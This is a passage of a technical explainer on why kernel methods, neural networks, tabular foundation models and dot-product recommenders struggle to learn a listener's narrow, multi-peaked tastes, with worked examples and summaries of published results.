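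Chu and Ghahramani choose the lengthscale by maximising the evidence, which is the probability of all the observed comparisons averaged over the curves the process allows. If the lengthscale is too long, hardly any of those curves fit two separate peaks. If it is too short, the process allows so many curves that few of them match the observed comparisons. Their method had significantly lower error than a support vector machine, an established kernel classifier, on three of five test datasets. On data about computer processors, it mispredicted 12.1% of comparisons, compared with 15.3% for the support vector machine. Giving each input feature its own lengthscale reduced the error on a housing dataset from 12.9% to 10.4%. Chu and Ghahramani derived the preferences in these tests from numerical quantities in the datasets, not from human choices.

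In Benavoli's worked example, a simulated person called Alice has three favourite room temperatures, for exercise, work and rest, so her preference curve has three peaks. A Gaussian process with a lengthscale of 1.5 degrees is trained on her choices between whole-degree temperatures from 10 to 25°C. After 19 comparisons, it gives no clear prediction of whether she prefers 20 degrees to 18. After 40, it correctly predicts with near certainty that she prefers 20, although she has never compared the two directly. A Gaussian process can therefore learn a preference with several peaks if the lengthscale suits them. But 16 temperatures form only 120 pairs, so Alice had answered a third of the possible comparisons for a single dimension.

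Some errors in comparisons look just like a peak. In another of Benavoli's simulations, each temperature had its own disturbance, which affected every comparison that included that temperature, as a draught in one room might. A model that treated the errors in different comparisons as unrelated fitted the disturbances as part of Alice's taste and understated the uncertainty in the result, even with 80 comparisons.

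### How many ratings a peak needs

A narrower bandwidth preserves more of the peak but averages over fewer ratings. For a wide class of kernel smoothers, Bengio and colleagues give the balance as

expected error = C₁ / (n hᵈ) + C₂ h⁴

where n is the number of ratings, d is the number of dimensions, and C₁ and C₂ do not depend on n. The first term is variance. A region of width h in d dimensions contains a number of ratings proportional to n × hᵈ, and averaging that many ratings divides the noise variance by the same number. The second term is squared bias. For the top of a peak like the listener's, the lost height is about h² / (2s²) when h is small, and squaring it gives h⁴ / (4s⁴). In this case C₂ = 1 / (4s⁴), so a peak half as wide has a C₂ sixteen times as large.

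Setting the derivative with respect to h to zero gives the best bandwidth:

h⁴⁺ᵈ = d C₁ / (4 C₂ n)

The best bandwidth therefore shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(4+d)). Substituting it back gives an error proportional to n^(−4/(4+d)). To halve the error, we need 2^((4+d)/4) times as much data, which is 2.4 times in one dimension and 11.3 times in ten. By the same formula, reaching the accuracy that 100 examples give in one dimension takes on the order of 400,000 examples in ten.

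In one dimension, a few ratings are enough to restore most of the height of the listener's peaks. If she rates songs spread evenly along the line, and her ratings have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3, the bandwidth that minimises the average squared error over the whole line is about 0.46 for 20 ratings, 0.29 for 100 and 0.17 for 1,000. Her peaks then keep 74%, 87% and 95% of their height. Adding ratings helps to show whether the peaks are flat because of heavy smoothing or too little data. If they rise when the modeller chooses a new bandwidth for the larger data set, too little data was the main cause. With the bandwidth fixed at 1, her peaks stay at 45% of their height no matter how many songs she rates.

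The number of ratings needed grows quickly with the number of dimensions. Suppose the songs fill a cube with sides of length 10, and we want to keep 90% of a peak's height while averaging over the equivalent of ten ratings. She would have to rate about 120 songs in one dimension and about 91,000 in three. If the peak is half as wide, keeping the same accuracy at its top takes twice as many ratings in one dimension, eight times as many in three and 1,024 times as many in ten.

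Neighbourhoods become large when there are many dimensions. Bengio and colleagues calculate that in d dimensions, a box holding a fraction p of evenly spread data must have sides covering p^(1/d) of the full range. In ten dimensions, a box that holds just 1% of the songs must cover 63% of the range in every direction, so songs counted as neighbours can be very different from each other. Real data rarely fill the space so evenly. If the songs lie close to a smooth surface with fewer dimensions, the size of a neighbourhood depends on the surface's dimensions instead, which is one reason a good embedding helps.

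No cleverer method can avoid this problem if it assumes only that the function is smooth. Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, proved the best rate that any estimator can guarantee. In terms of squared error, it is

n^(−2s/(2s+d))

where s is now the degree of smoothness, roughly the number of times the function is differentiable, and not the width of a peak. With s = 2 this is the rate of the kernel smoother above. A smoother function allows a faster rate, but that is little comfort here. The listener's curve is differentiable any number of times, and would be if her peaks were a hundred times narrower. Their width changes the constant in front of the rate, which can matter more than the exponent when a listener has rated only 50 songs.

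Stone's rate describes the average error, which a missing peak barely increases when there are several dimensions. In the three-dimensional cube, a model that predicts zero liking for every song has a typical error of only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, because her two genres occupy so little of the space. Stone's rate for the error at the worst point differs from the average rate only by a logarithmic factor, so the fit must eventually recover the peak too, but this can take far more ratings than anyone gives.

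### Functions with many ups and downs

These rates describe how the error falls as data accumulate. Bengio and colleagues instead ask how many examples a kernel method needs, at minimum, to represent a function at all. They consider predictions that are sums of bell-shaped bumps of equal width, one centered at each training example, each with its own positive or negative weight. Support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel have this form, and so do the scores in Chu and Ghahramani's method.

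Their first result is that a sum of k such bumps, plus a constant, can cross zero at most 2k times along a straight line through the input space. If the right answer changes sign at least 2k times along the line, the method needs at least k bumps and so at least k training examples. The longer 2005 report illustrates this with a wavy boundary between two classes that a line crosses 19 times, so the method needs at least ten bumps. If the listener "likes" every song that scores above 0.5, her answer changes four times between 0 and 10, and she needs at least two bumps, one for each genre. Two bumps is a mild requirement, and the bound applies only to fitting the boundary exactly. According to the longer report, a much simpler boundary may do almost as well if most examples lie far from the true one.

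The second result, on the parity function, is more severe. This function takes d yes-or-no attributes and gives one answer if the number of yeses is even and the opposite if it is odd. Changing any single attribute reverses the answer, so every point's nearest neighbours have the opposite label. Bengio and colleagues prove that solving parity with equal-width bumps placed on data points requires at least 2^(d−1) bumps, which is 16,384 for 15 attributes. When they trained a support vector machine on 4,000 of the 32,768 possible inputs with 15 attributes, it was wrong on 90% of the test points. Nearly 90% of those points differed from their nearest training example in exactly one attribute, and the machine's predictions were much like those of a method that copies the nearest label. If the bumps could sit anywhere, d + 1 would be enough, so the difficulty comes largely from tying each bump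 to an example. Few tastes resemble parity on 15 attributes, but someone who likes songs that are fast or sad but not both has a parity function on two.

The third result is about label propagation, which spreads a few known labels through a network of similar items. It minimises the misfit to the known labels plus the squared differences between the scores of linked items, a measure of smoothness much like the one Valko uses for recommenders. Bengio and colleagues prove that the number of separate regions in the result cannot exceed the number of labels. If a region of predicted "likes" contained no rated song and was surrounded by predicted "dislikes", setting every score in it to zero would reduce the differences across its border without worsening the fit to any rating, so the original scores could not have been the minimum. The listener's line has five regions, two of songs she likes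 and three of songs she doesn't, so label propagation needs at least five ratings to reproduce them. In practice it may need many more, since the ratings have to be in the right places.

Functions with many variations may still be learnable, and Bengio and colleagues do not conclude otherwise. Parity, like their sine wave, has a short description that a method could find if it didn't rely on smoothness alone. A person's taste may have one too. If someone loves every song with seven beats to the bar and the embedding ignores rhythm, their taste has dozens of peaks, but one sentence describes them all. If a listener came to love two genres through two old friends, there may be no short rule, and a method would have to learn each peak separately.

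### Changing the bandwidth from place to place

A single bandwidth is a poor compromise for a curve that is flat in most places and sharp in a few. For the listener with 100 noisy ratings, the best single bandwidth is 0.29, but the best local bandwidth would be about 0.18 at the top of a peak and about 0.9 at position 5, where the curve is flat. Using these local values would cut the expected squared error by about a third at the peak and by two-thirds at position 5. Much of the gain comes from the flat stretches, where a wide average removes noise without distorting the curve.

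Nobody knows in advance where the peaks are, so Lepski, Mammen and Spokoiny (1997), in *Optimal Spatial Adaptation to Inhomogeneous Smoothness*, use the data to choose the bandwidth at each point. They compute the estimate at that point with many bandwidths and keep the largest one whose estimate does not differ significantly from those with smaller bandwidths. At position 5, the listener's smoothed curve is 0.00 with a bandwidth of 0.5 and 0.02 with a bandwidth of 1. These values are close enough that the rule accepts the wider bandwidth. At position 2, the values are 0.71 and 0.45, and the rule rejects the wider bandwidth if there are enough ratings for this gap to exceed the noise.

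In simulations with 2,048 noisy observations, the rule recovered four standard test curves, including one with a row of narrow bumps. The results looked similar to those of the best alternatives, but they depended on a constant that the user has to set, and Lepski and colleagues say that how to choose it needs more investigation. Not knowing how smooth the function is at each point also unavoidably makes the estimate less accurate, as if the noise variance were multiplied by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the sample size.

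Decision trees reach a similar result by cutting the space into pieces and predicting one value for each. Because the data determine where the cuts fall, a tree can describe the listener with four cuts, one on each side of each peak, and leave the long stretches between the peaks whole. This flexibility is one suggested reason trees remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data.

Wavelet methods write the curve as a sum of small waves, each with its own position and width. They then shrink the coefficients, setting most of the small ones to zero because they are probably noise. A few narrow waves have large coefficients at a sharp peak, but none do in a flat stretch. *Minimax estimation via wavelet shrinkage* (Donoho and Johnstone, 1998) describes the method as behaving like a kernel whose shape and bandwidth vary from point to point with the data.

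Donoho and Johnstone also proved that no linear method can match this on certain functions. A method is linear if its prediction is a weighted sum of the ratings, with weights that depend only on where the rated songs are. Kernel smoothing with a fixed bandwidth and a Gaussian process fitted to ratings with a fixed lengthscale are both linear. The functions belong to Besov spaces, which limit a function's overall roughness. When a space's parameter p is below 2, its functions may have spikes or jumps in a few places if they are smooth elsewhere. A linear method has to use narrow weights everywhere to catch a spike that could be anywhere, so its predictions are noisier everywhere.

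Suzuki (2018), in *Adaptivity of deep ReLU network for learning*, extended the comparison to deep neural networks. In one such class of functions on a line, the best methods have an error proportional to n^(−2/3), where n is the number of data points, while linear methods do no better than n^(−1/2). Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes about 32 times as much data with the best methods and at least 100 times as much with linear ones. Suzuki proved that deep networks can achieve the best rate, apart from logarithmic factors, because they can build a function from bumps of different widths and put the narrow ones where the function changes sharply.

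Neural networks gain less over linear methods when the function's slope changes abruptly but the function itself does not jump. *Near-Minimax Optimal Estimation With Shallow ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) gives error rates of n^(−4/5) for networks with a single hidden layer and n^(−3/4) for any linear method. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes about 18 times as much data with the networks and 22 times as much with a linear method. In this simple setting, the networks do exactly as well as older adaptive methods such as wavelets and splines, so the advantage comes from adapting to the data and does not require depth.

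These theorems show what networks can represent and what the best-fitting network would achieve. Suzuki calls his bound "ideal" because it assumes that training finds that network, which is hard to guarantee. His main rate still slows as dimensions are added, and he avoids most of this slowdown only by assuming a stronger kind of smoothness. This stronger smoothness holds, for example, when a person's liking is the sum of separate smooth functions of tempo, loudness and so on. The theorems also concern average error, but the error at the worst point matters more for a narrow peak. *Sup-Norm Convergence of Deep Neural Network Estimator for Nonparametric Regression* (2023) obtains a corresponding result for that error, but it uses a special procedure that includes adversarial training, in which the network learns from deliberately disturbed inputs.

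### When a peak holds no ratings

None of these methods can recover a peak from ratings that miss it. At each genre, the listener's curve is above half height over about 12% of the line. If she has rated six songs at random, there is a 47% chance that none of them falls in the region around 8. She needs about 24 ratings for a 95% chance of at least one there. In the three-dimensional cube, the region covers less than a thousandth of the space, and she needs about 3,500 ratings for the same chance.

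Adaptive methods don't solve this, since they narrow the bandwidth only where the data show a change. If every song she has rated between 6 and 10 falls outside the peak, those ratings are all close to zero, and a wide bandwidth fits them perfectly. Kernel machines have a related problem. Bengio and colleagues show that as a new point moves away from all the training examples, the sum of bumps fades and the prediction approaches a constant. This is common in high dimensions, where most new points are far from every example. For the same reason, the tastes in Feldman's model that never appear in the training data can't be learned.

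A Gaussian process's variance at least shows where evidence is lacking. After the single rating at 2 in the earlier example, the variance falls from 1 to 0.2 for songs at 2 and stays at 1 for songs at 8. Chu and Ghahramani suggest using this uncertainty to choose which comparison to ask for next. A service could then play her a song near 8 and find the peak. But the model would be equally uncertain about every other region she has not tried, and three dimensions contain many hundreds of regions that size. To find her peak with fewer questions, the service needs evidence beyond her own ratings, such as the history of someone else who loves both genres.

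## Do neural networks also favour smooth functions?

A neural network has no bandwidth for a modeller to set. Suzuki proved that a deep network can fit narrow peaks beside flat stretches if training finds the best-fitting network. In practice, training starts from random parameters and improves them in small steps, and it usually fits the slowly varying parts of a function long before the rapidly varying ones, a tendency called spectral bias.

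The name comes from the practice of writing a curve as a sum of waves, called its spectrum. Broad features need only slow waves, while narrow features need fast ones too. On the line of songs from 0 to 10, the average listener's curve consists almost entirely of a constant and waves with one or two cycles. The curve of the listener with two peaks also contains waves with up to seven or eight cycles. If training stops before the network fits these faster waves, her peaks come out too low and too wide, much as they do after kernel smoothing.

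### How training time depends on frequency

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, moves every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. All songs share the same parameters, so a step that corrects the prediction for one song also shifts the predictions for others. When the network trains on song x′, the prediction for song x shifts in proportion to

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

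where ∇f(x) lists how much the prediction for x changes with each parameter. This function is the neural tangent kernel. In a very wide network it barely changes during training, so the network behaves like a kernel method with K as its measure of similarity.

Let e be the list of errors on the rated songs, and let t be the training time, the number of steps multiplied by their size. The errors then change at the rate

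de/dt = −K e

where K is now the table of kernel values for every pair of rated songs. Certain patterns of error keep their shape under this rule and only shrink. They are the kernel's eigenfunctions, and each has an eigenvalue λ that sets its speed. If the errors contain an amount c of one pattern, then dc/dt = −λc, which gives

c(t) = c(0) × e^(−λt)

At t = 5, a component with λ = 1 has 0.7% of its error left, and one with λ = 0.01 has 95%. The second component needs t = 500 to get down to 0.7%.

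Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, proved a version of this result for wide networks with one hidden layer, in which (1 − λ)^T replaces the exponential and T is the number of steps. They also studied inputs spread evenly over a sphere, where the eigenfunctions are waves of increasing frequency k. For high-frequency waves, their lower bound on the eigenvalues is proportional to k^(−d−1), where d is the dimension of the sphere. If the eigenvalues follow this bound, a wave with twice the frequency takes four times as long to learn on a circle and 1,024 times as long on a nine-dimensional sphere. The proof also requires a wider network as λ shrinks, so a narrower network may learn only the low-frequency waves.

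The two listeners' curves show what this does to a peak. Suppose that the eigenvalue is 1 for the constant and 1/m² for a wave with m cycles along the line, the same rate of decline as on a circle. If the network starts by predicting zero everywhere and trains on accurate ratings from the whole line, the peaks reach these shares of their true height:

| Training time t | Listener with two peaks | Average listener |
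|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 61% |
| 5 | 61% | 98% |
| 25 | 89% | 100% |
| 80 | 98% | 100% |

Her peaks are a quarter as wide as his and take 16 times as long to reach 98%. More ratings would not shorten this time, because the example already assumes ratings everywhere.

A network whose kernel stays fixed during training is a linear method in Donoho and Johnstone's sense, so it cannot match adaptive methods on functions with isolated spikes. The advantage Suzuki proved for deep networks must therefore come from networks whose kernel changes, as it can at ordinary widths.

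### What the experiments found

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a network with six hidden layers on a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50 cycles over the input range. The network learned the slow waves first, even when the fastest wave was ten times as large as the slowest and fitting the large waves first would have reduced the error more. Random changes to a trained network's parameters damaged the fast waves much more than the slow ones, which suggests that fast waves need many parameters to be closely coordinated. Part of the paper's explanation is that the size of a network's weights limits its Lipschitz constant, the maximum steepness of its function, and the weights grow only gradually during training.

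They found similar behaviour on photographs of handwritten digits. They added a wave to the training labels as noise and measured the error on held-back images with correct labels. A slow wave made the network less accurate throughout training. With a fast wave, the error first fell and then rose, because the network learned the digits before it learned the noise.

Those experiments used small networks on simple tasks. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) tested larger image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The networks fitted low-frequency label noise almost immediately but had not learned the highest-frequency noise after 250 passes through the data. Wider networks learned a given frequency more readily.

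In a second test, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues gradually blended one image into another and recorded how quickly the predictions changed. In the more accurate networks, predictions changed more abruptly between images of different classes and more smoothly between images of the same class. An accurate classifier therefore has steep slopes where the labels change. In principle, a network could draw an equally steep boundary around each of the listener's two genres. But CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, and few listeners rate 5,000 songs from one genre. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that networks learn faster where training examples are denser. A network would therefore be slow to learn a narrow peak in a rarely rated genre, both because the peak is narrow and because there are few ratings near it.

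These experiments establish that the bias exists, but not that it explains why large networks predict new data so well. Belis, Bowles and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral methods*, still describe that explanation as a hypothesis.

### When slow learning becomes no learning

According to the formula for c(t), a network trained for long enough would fit every component, so spectral bias alone only delays the fitting of a peak. But if training stops early, the remaining error is permanent. For example, if training ends at t = 5, the component with λ = 0.01 keeps 95% of its initial error.

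Stopping training early is often right. In the digit experiment, the fast wave was noise, and the network performed best before it had learned the wave. The usual rule is to stop when the average error on held-back data no longer improves. In a model of many listeners, further training might raise one listener's narrow peaks and also fit the noise in everyone else's ratings. If fitting the noise raises the average error more than fitting her peaks lowers it, training stops and her peaks stay low, even though her own predictions were still improving.

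Weight decay, the penalty on large parameters, has a similar effect. The algebra is simplest for a version that pulls the parameters back towards their starting values with strength μ. However long the training lasts, the network then learns only a share

λ / (λ + μ)

of each component. With μ = 0.1, that is 91% of a component with λ = 1 and 9% of one with λ = 0.01. In the example above, the average listener's peak would settle at 90% of its height and the other listener's peaks at 63%. A Gaussian process shrinks components by the same formula, with the variance of the rating errors in place of μ. There, the amount of shrinkage follows from how noisy the ratings are. In a network, the modeller usually chooses μ by trying several values and comparing the average error, which again gives little weight to a rare taste.

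### Rearranging the inputs

How quickly a function varies depends on how its inputs lie in space. Rahaman and colleagues demonstrated this by placing the points of a line on a flower-shaped closed curve in the plane and training networks on the same waves as before, but with up to 200 cycles. The more petals the flower had, the more easily the network learned the fast waves. This is because a point's distance from the centre of the flower is a simple function in the plane, yet on a flower with 20 petals it rises and falls 20 times along the curve. A network can therefore produce a fast wave along the curve from a slowly varying function of its inputs.

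The same trick can help with preferences. If an embedding bent the line of songs so that positions 2 and 8 lay high in the plane and position 5 lay low, height alone would be a good first estimate of the listener's liking. Her liking would still peak twice along the original line, but the network would only have to learn that it rises with height.

A modeller can also supply fast waves directly. Periodic features give the network sin(2πmx/10) and cos(2πmx/10) for several values of m, in addition to the position x. A wave with three cycles is then a multiple of one of the inputs, so the network can learn it early. The two largest waves in the listener's curve have two and three cycles, so these features would let the network fit her peaks much sooner. The network would also fit any noise at the same frequencies sooner, so the modeller needs some idea of which frequencies matter.

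*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) supports the view that the bias is adjustable. It finds that a network's preference for simple functions depends heavily on its activation functions, the simple nonlinear functions applied inside each layer. It also finds that different tasks benefit from different activation functions, although the usual preference for simplicity works very well on average.

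### Sensitivity in transformers

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, often work with discrete inputs such as words. Waves are a less natural measure for these inputs, so researchers use sensitivity instead. For a function of yes-or-no attributes, the sensitivity at an input is the number of attributes that would each change the answer if flipped alone. Parity on ten attributes has a sensitivity of 10 at every input, and a function that always gives the same answer has a sensitivity of 0. According to *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026), earlier studies found that transformers learn functions of lower average sensitivity than LSTMs, an older type of network for sequences, and that they have difficulty with parity.

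*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that a version of this bias is present before training begins. For sufficiently long inputs, a transformer with random parameters always has some input at which no single flip changes the answer. The theorem has little bearing on inputs of practical length, where transformers learned the function that simply returns the first attribute. That function has a sensitivity of 1 everywhere, so the theorem would seem to rule it out.

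A bias towards low average sensitivity is a poor explanation for why models miss narrow tastes. Suppose that ten yes-or-no attributes describe each song, and a listener loves only two of the 1,024 possible combinations, which are very different from each other. At each of her favourites, flipping any attribute changes the answer, so the sensitivity there is 10. Nearly everywhere else it is 0, so the average is only about 0.04. Her taste is therefore far from parity, and a bias against high average sensitivity would hardly penalise it. However, predicting "dislike" for every song has an average sensitivity of exactly 0 and is right for 1,022 of the 1,024 combinations. If the training data contains few examples of her favourites, it does little to move a model away from that answer.

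Errors in the inputs strengthen the bias towards simple functions. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) studies transformers trained on attributes that are sometimes wrong, as song tags often are. The best predictor from such attributes is on average less sensitive than the true function, and the transformers generally learned something like that predictor instead of the true function. The reason is similar to that in kernel smoothing. If each tag is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, the part of a preference that depends on one tag shrinks to 80% of its size in the best predictor, and a part that depends on the parity of five tags shrinks to 33%. The same shrinkage would affect a transformer with no bias, but a bias towards low sensitivity also makes a transformer less likely to find the true function when the data would allow it.

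### Trees and networks on tables

The best-known practical evidence for the bias comes from tabular data, which has a row for each case and a column for each feature. In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) compared three decision-tree methods with four kinds of neural network on 45 datasets, limiting most training sets to 10,000 rows. They tried about 400 settings of each method on each dataset, and the tree methods did better on average however many settings they allowed.

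To find out why, Grinsztajn and colleagues smoothed the training labels with a kernel smoother, then tested the models on the original labels. Light smoothing markedly reduced the trees' accuracy but hardly affected the networks'. The trees had evidently learned fine detail in the labels that the networks had not.

For example, on a dataset about electricity prices, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) reached 85% accuracy on the test data and a plain neural network reached 80%, both with default settings and the two most important features. The forest learned irregular patterns along the date column, where the network drew a smoother boundary. Grinsztajn and colleagues found it hard, though not impossible, to find settings that let a network learn these patterns.

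The smoothing test does not show how much of the trees' lead comes from irregular functions. Grinsztajn and colleagues used only classification tasks with numerical features and kept the five most important features of each dataset, because kernel smoothing works badly in high dimensions. Other experiments in the paper point to two further causes. Adding uninformative columns hurt plain networks more than trees. Rotating the data, so that each new column mixed the old ones, put the networks ahead, which means the trees' advantage depended partly on each column being meaningful by itself. A tree cuts along one column at a time, so it can isolate a range of dates with two cuts, but after a rotation the same range becomes a diagonal band that takes many cuts to isolate.

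The test also cannot separate the effects of the network's structure and its training. All the networks were trained with early stopping, which by itself can leave fast components unlearned. On most of the few datasets large enough to compare, increasing the training set from 10,000 to 50,000 rows narrowed the gap, so a lack of data probably also contributed.

### Learning the prior from synthetic tables

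Since then, a different kind of network, the tabular foundation model, has overtaken the trees on many benchmarks. It is a transformer pretrained on millions of tables, usually artificial ones. Given a new table with some labelled rows, it predicts the missing labels in a single pass, without further training. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that the company's model beat tuned versions of three leading boosted-tree methods in at least 80% of comparisons on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets. On 13 larger datasets, with up to a million training rows, the model also beat trees tuned for eight hours.

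Other researchers report similar results, but trees remain useful. Cannistraci and Vogt (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, tested eight such models on 171 classification datasets, eight of them clinical. After they replaced half of the layers in one model, TabFM, with a simple linear map, it still outperformed tuned boosted trees. But they call boosted trees "highly competitive", and trees run efficiently on ordinary processors. A win rate of 80% also means that trees win up to a fifth of the comparisons.

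These models work by approximating an average over possible explanations of the data:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(φ | D) dφ

Here D is the labelled rows, x is the new row, and φ is a process that could have generated the table. A Gaussian process averages in the same way, but over curves whose smoothness the modeller sets with a lengthscale. In a tabular foundation model, the smoothness depends on the program that generates the artificial tables. If the program often generates tables with abrupt steps, the model will predict abrupt steps from modest evidence. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) points out that the predictions are close to optimal only for tasks that this prior captures adequately.

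Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Prior*, measured how much the artificial tables matter. They trained the same small transformer with the same amount of computing each time and changed only the program that generated the tables. They scored each version on 31 real datasets by its ROC-AUC, which for two classes is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The version trained with the first TabPFN's generator scored 0.52, barely better than guessing, and the version trained with their best generator scored 0.83. Each version trained on only 40,000 artificial tables, so the scores would be closer together if every version had trained fully.

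Abrupt functions do not seem to account for most of that gain. Adding tree-based relationships, which produce steps, to an earlier generator's otherwise smooth tables raised the score only from 0.52 to 0.58. Most of the improvement came with a wider variety of mechanisms, especially from combining several kinds in the same table. This fits Grinsztajn and colleagues' finding that irregular functions were one of several difficulties.

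Fast waves provide a more direct test. *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?* (2025) gave the original model simple repeating patterns on a line and found that it neither filled in the gaps nor continued the pattern. A later version, TabPFN-2.5, fitted ordinary sine waves well but fast ones poorly. Prior Labs then improved the waves in its artificial training tables and reports that TabPFN-3 performs well at all frequencies. The company also changed the network's structure, so the new tables may not explain all of the improvement. Still, spectral bias predicts difficulty with fast waves, and a change to the training tasks appears to have largely removed it.

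The smoothness assumption itself is still there in a new form. Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, found that TabPFNv2, an earlier version, in effect takes a weighted vote among the labelled rows, in which a few rows similar to the new one get most of the weight. When they forced the weights to be equal, accuracy fell from 87% to 49%. The classification version of TabPFN-3 has such a vote built in. Its prediction is

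Σ αₙ yₙ

where yₙ is the label of row n and the weights αₙ add up to one. A kernel smoother has the same form. The difference is that a kernel smoother computes its weights from distances in the original columns, while TabPFN-3 computes them from representations that depend on the whole table.

Another model, TabICLv2, averages the representations of all the rows in each class and picks the class whose average is nearest to the new row. If this rule used raw positions on the line, it would put the centre of the songs the listener loves at 5. The rule works in TabICLv2 because earlier layers have already moved rows with the same label close together, as an embedding might do with her two genres. Pretraining has therefore fitted the measure of similarity to the data, but the model still assumes that similar rows have similar labels.

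Some functions need more of this rearranging than others. When Cannistraci and Vogt kept only one transformer layer and replaced the rest with a linear map, accuracy fell only slightly on most datasets. Averaged across six of the models, it fell most on monks-2, whose labels follow a logical rule. A taste for songs that are fast or sad but not both is a rule of the same general kind, and a model may need several layers to represent it.

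Such a model's ability to learn the listener's taste from a few ratings would depend on how many of the artificial listeners in its training data shared that taste. Suppose they all love songs near 2, some also love songs near 8, and 10% of recorded likes and dislikes are wrong. If 20% of the artificial listeners have the second peak, a single "like" near 8 raises the probability that she has it from 20% to 69%. If only 1% have it, one "like" raises the probability to 8%, and it takes three to reach 88%. If none have it, the probability stays at zero however many songs near 8 she likes.

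## Can one vector per person represent several separate interests?

More ratings and longer training help only if the model can express the listener's taste at all. Many recommenders are dot-product models, which give each person an embedding u and each item an embedding v, both with d numbers, and compute the score

u · v = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_d v_d

Services favour this form because a computer can quickly search millions of item embeddings for the highest scores. Ohsaka and Togashi (2023), in *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems*, point out that many neural recommenders are dot-product models too. If a network's last layer computes every item's score as a weighted sum of the same d numbers, those numbers are the person's embedding, however complicated the earlier layers are.

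### The song in the middle

Suppose that the embedding of song M lies exactly halfway between those of songs A and B. Then for every listener,

u · M = (u · A + u · B) / 2

A listener who scores A and B at 1 must also score M at 1. No choice of u can describe someone who loves A and B but dislikes M, however much data is available. More generally, if M's embedding is a weighted average of several other songs' embeddings, its score is the same weighted average of their scores, so M can never score higher than all of them and be a listener's first recommendation. *Stolen Probability* describes this effect in language models, where other words' probabilities limit the probability of a word whose embedding lies inside the cloud of embeddings.

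Many systems scale every embedding to length 1, which places all songs on a sphere. No song can then lie at the straight-line midpoint between two songs the listener likes, but a song whose vector points midway between them scores even higher than that midpoint would. If A and B are 60 degrees apart and M points midway between them, a listener who scores A and B at 0.80 scores M at 1.60/√3 ≈ 0.92.

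One vector can represent two separate interests if no disliked song lies between them. Say a listener's two favourite songs, A and B, have vectors of length 1 at right angles. A listener vector of length 1 halfway between them scores both songs at 0.71 and scores zero for any song at right angles to both. A disliked song in the middle would outscore both favourites, but extra dimensions make this less likely. Out of a million songs pointing in random directions, about 250,000 would outscore both favourites in two dimensions, about 7,500 in ten, and almost certainly none in 100. Real songs don't point in random directions, however, and a song that mixes two genres may well lie between them.

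### Two peaks in four dimensions

If a song's embedding in the running example is just its position x, the score is u times x, which either rises or falls along the whole line. Ohsaka and Togashi note that a one-dimensional model can produce only two rankings, one the reverse of the other.

With the embedding (x, x²), the score can follow a parabola. The vector (10, −1) describes the average listener:

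10x − x² = 25 − (x − 5)²

This is the ideal-point model from marketing, written as a dot product. With two dimensions, a person's favourite can be anywhere on the line, but they can't have two separate favourites because their score along the line is a parabola, which has at most one peak.

In general, the embedding (x, x², …, xᵈ) makes each person's score a polynomial of degree d. Its constant term is missing, but a constant would raise every song equally and leave the ranking unchanged. A curve with m separate peaks inside the line has m − 1 valleys between them, so its slope is zero at 2m − 1 points at least. The slope of a polynomial of degree d is a polynomial of degree d − 1, which is zero at no more than d − 1 points. The embedding therefore needs at least 2m dimensions, or four for the listener with two peaks. The vector (320, −132, 20, −1) works for her:

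320x − 132x² + 20x³ − x⁴ = 256 − (x − 2)²(x − 8)²

It scores the songs at 2 and 8 at 256, the song at 5 at 175, and the songs at 0 and 10 at zero. It correctly ranks the songs at 2 and 8 highest, but it scores some other songs too high. She is indifferent to the song at 5, just as she is to those at 0 and 10, and she hardly likes the song at 3, which scores 231. Matching the flat stretches of her curve would take more dimensions.

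This count assumes that the songs' positions along the curve are fixed. If the songs could be rearranged for her alone, one dimension would be enough. But all listeners share the same item embeddings, so the number of dimensions needed depends on how many different combinations of songs people love.

### How many rankings fit in d dimensions

Ohsaka and Togashi count the rankings that a dot-product model can produce once the item embeddings are fixed. For two songs A and B, the listeners who score them equally are those whose vector u satisfies u · (A − B) = 0. These vectors lie on a line through the origin in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a hyperplane in general. The hyperplane separates listeners who prefer A from those who prefer B.

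A catalogue of n songs has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair adds one hyperplane. Together, the hyperplanes divide the space of possible listeners into wedge-shaped regions. All listeners in a region rank the songs identically, and crossing into another region reverses at least one pair, so the number of possible rankings equals the number of regions. Four songs in a plane give six lines, which make at most 12 regions, so at least half of the 24 conceivable orderings are impossible.

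From the known formula for such regions, Ohsaka and Togashi derive an upper limit on the number of different top-K lists:

n^min(K, 2d)

Ohsaka and Togashi also prove that, for well-placed items, the number of possible rankings grows exponentially with the dimension d. However, even a low dimension allows a great many rankings. Two dimensions allow about a trillion orderings of a million songs, more than a hundred for each person alive. But if the song at position x has the embedding (x, x²), none of these orderings puts the songs at 2 and 8 above those at 0, 5 and 10. The theorem limits the number of rankings but doesn't identify which ones are missing, as Ohsaka and Togashi acknowledge. For short lists, the limit also stops mattering at a low dimension. With K = 10 and at least five dimensions, it is n¹⁰, which no model could exceed anyway.

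Their second theorem concerns popular items. Let L be a niche song and P₁, P₂ and so on be hits, and suppose a listener prefers every hit to L. Now take any song with the embedding

s = L + λ₁(P₁ − L) + λ₂(P₂ − L) + …

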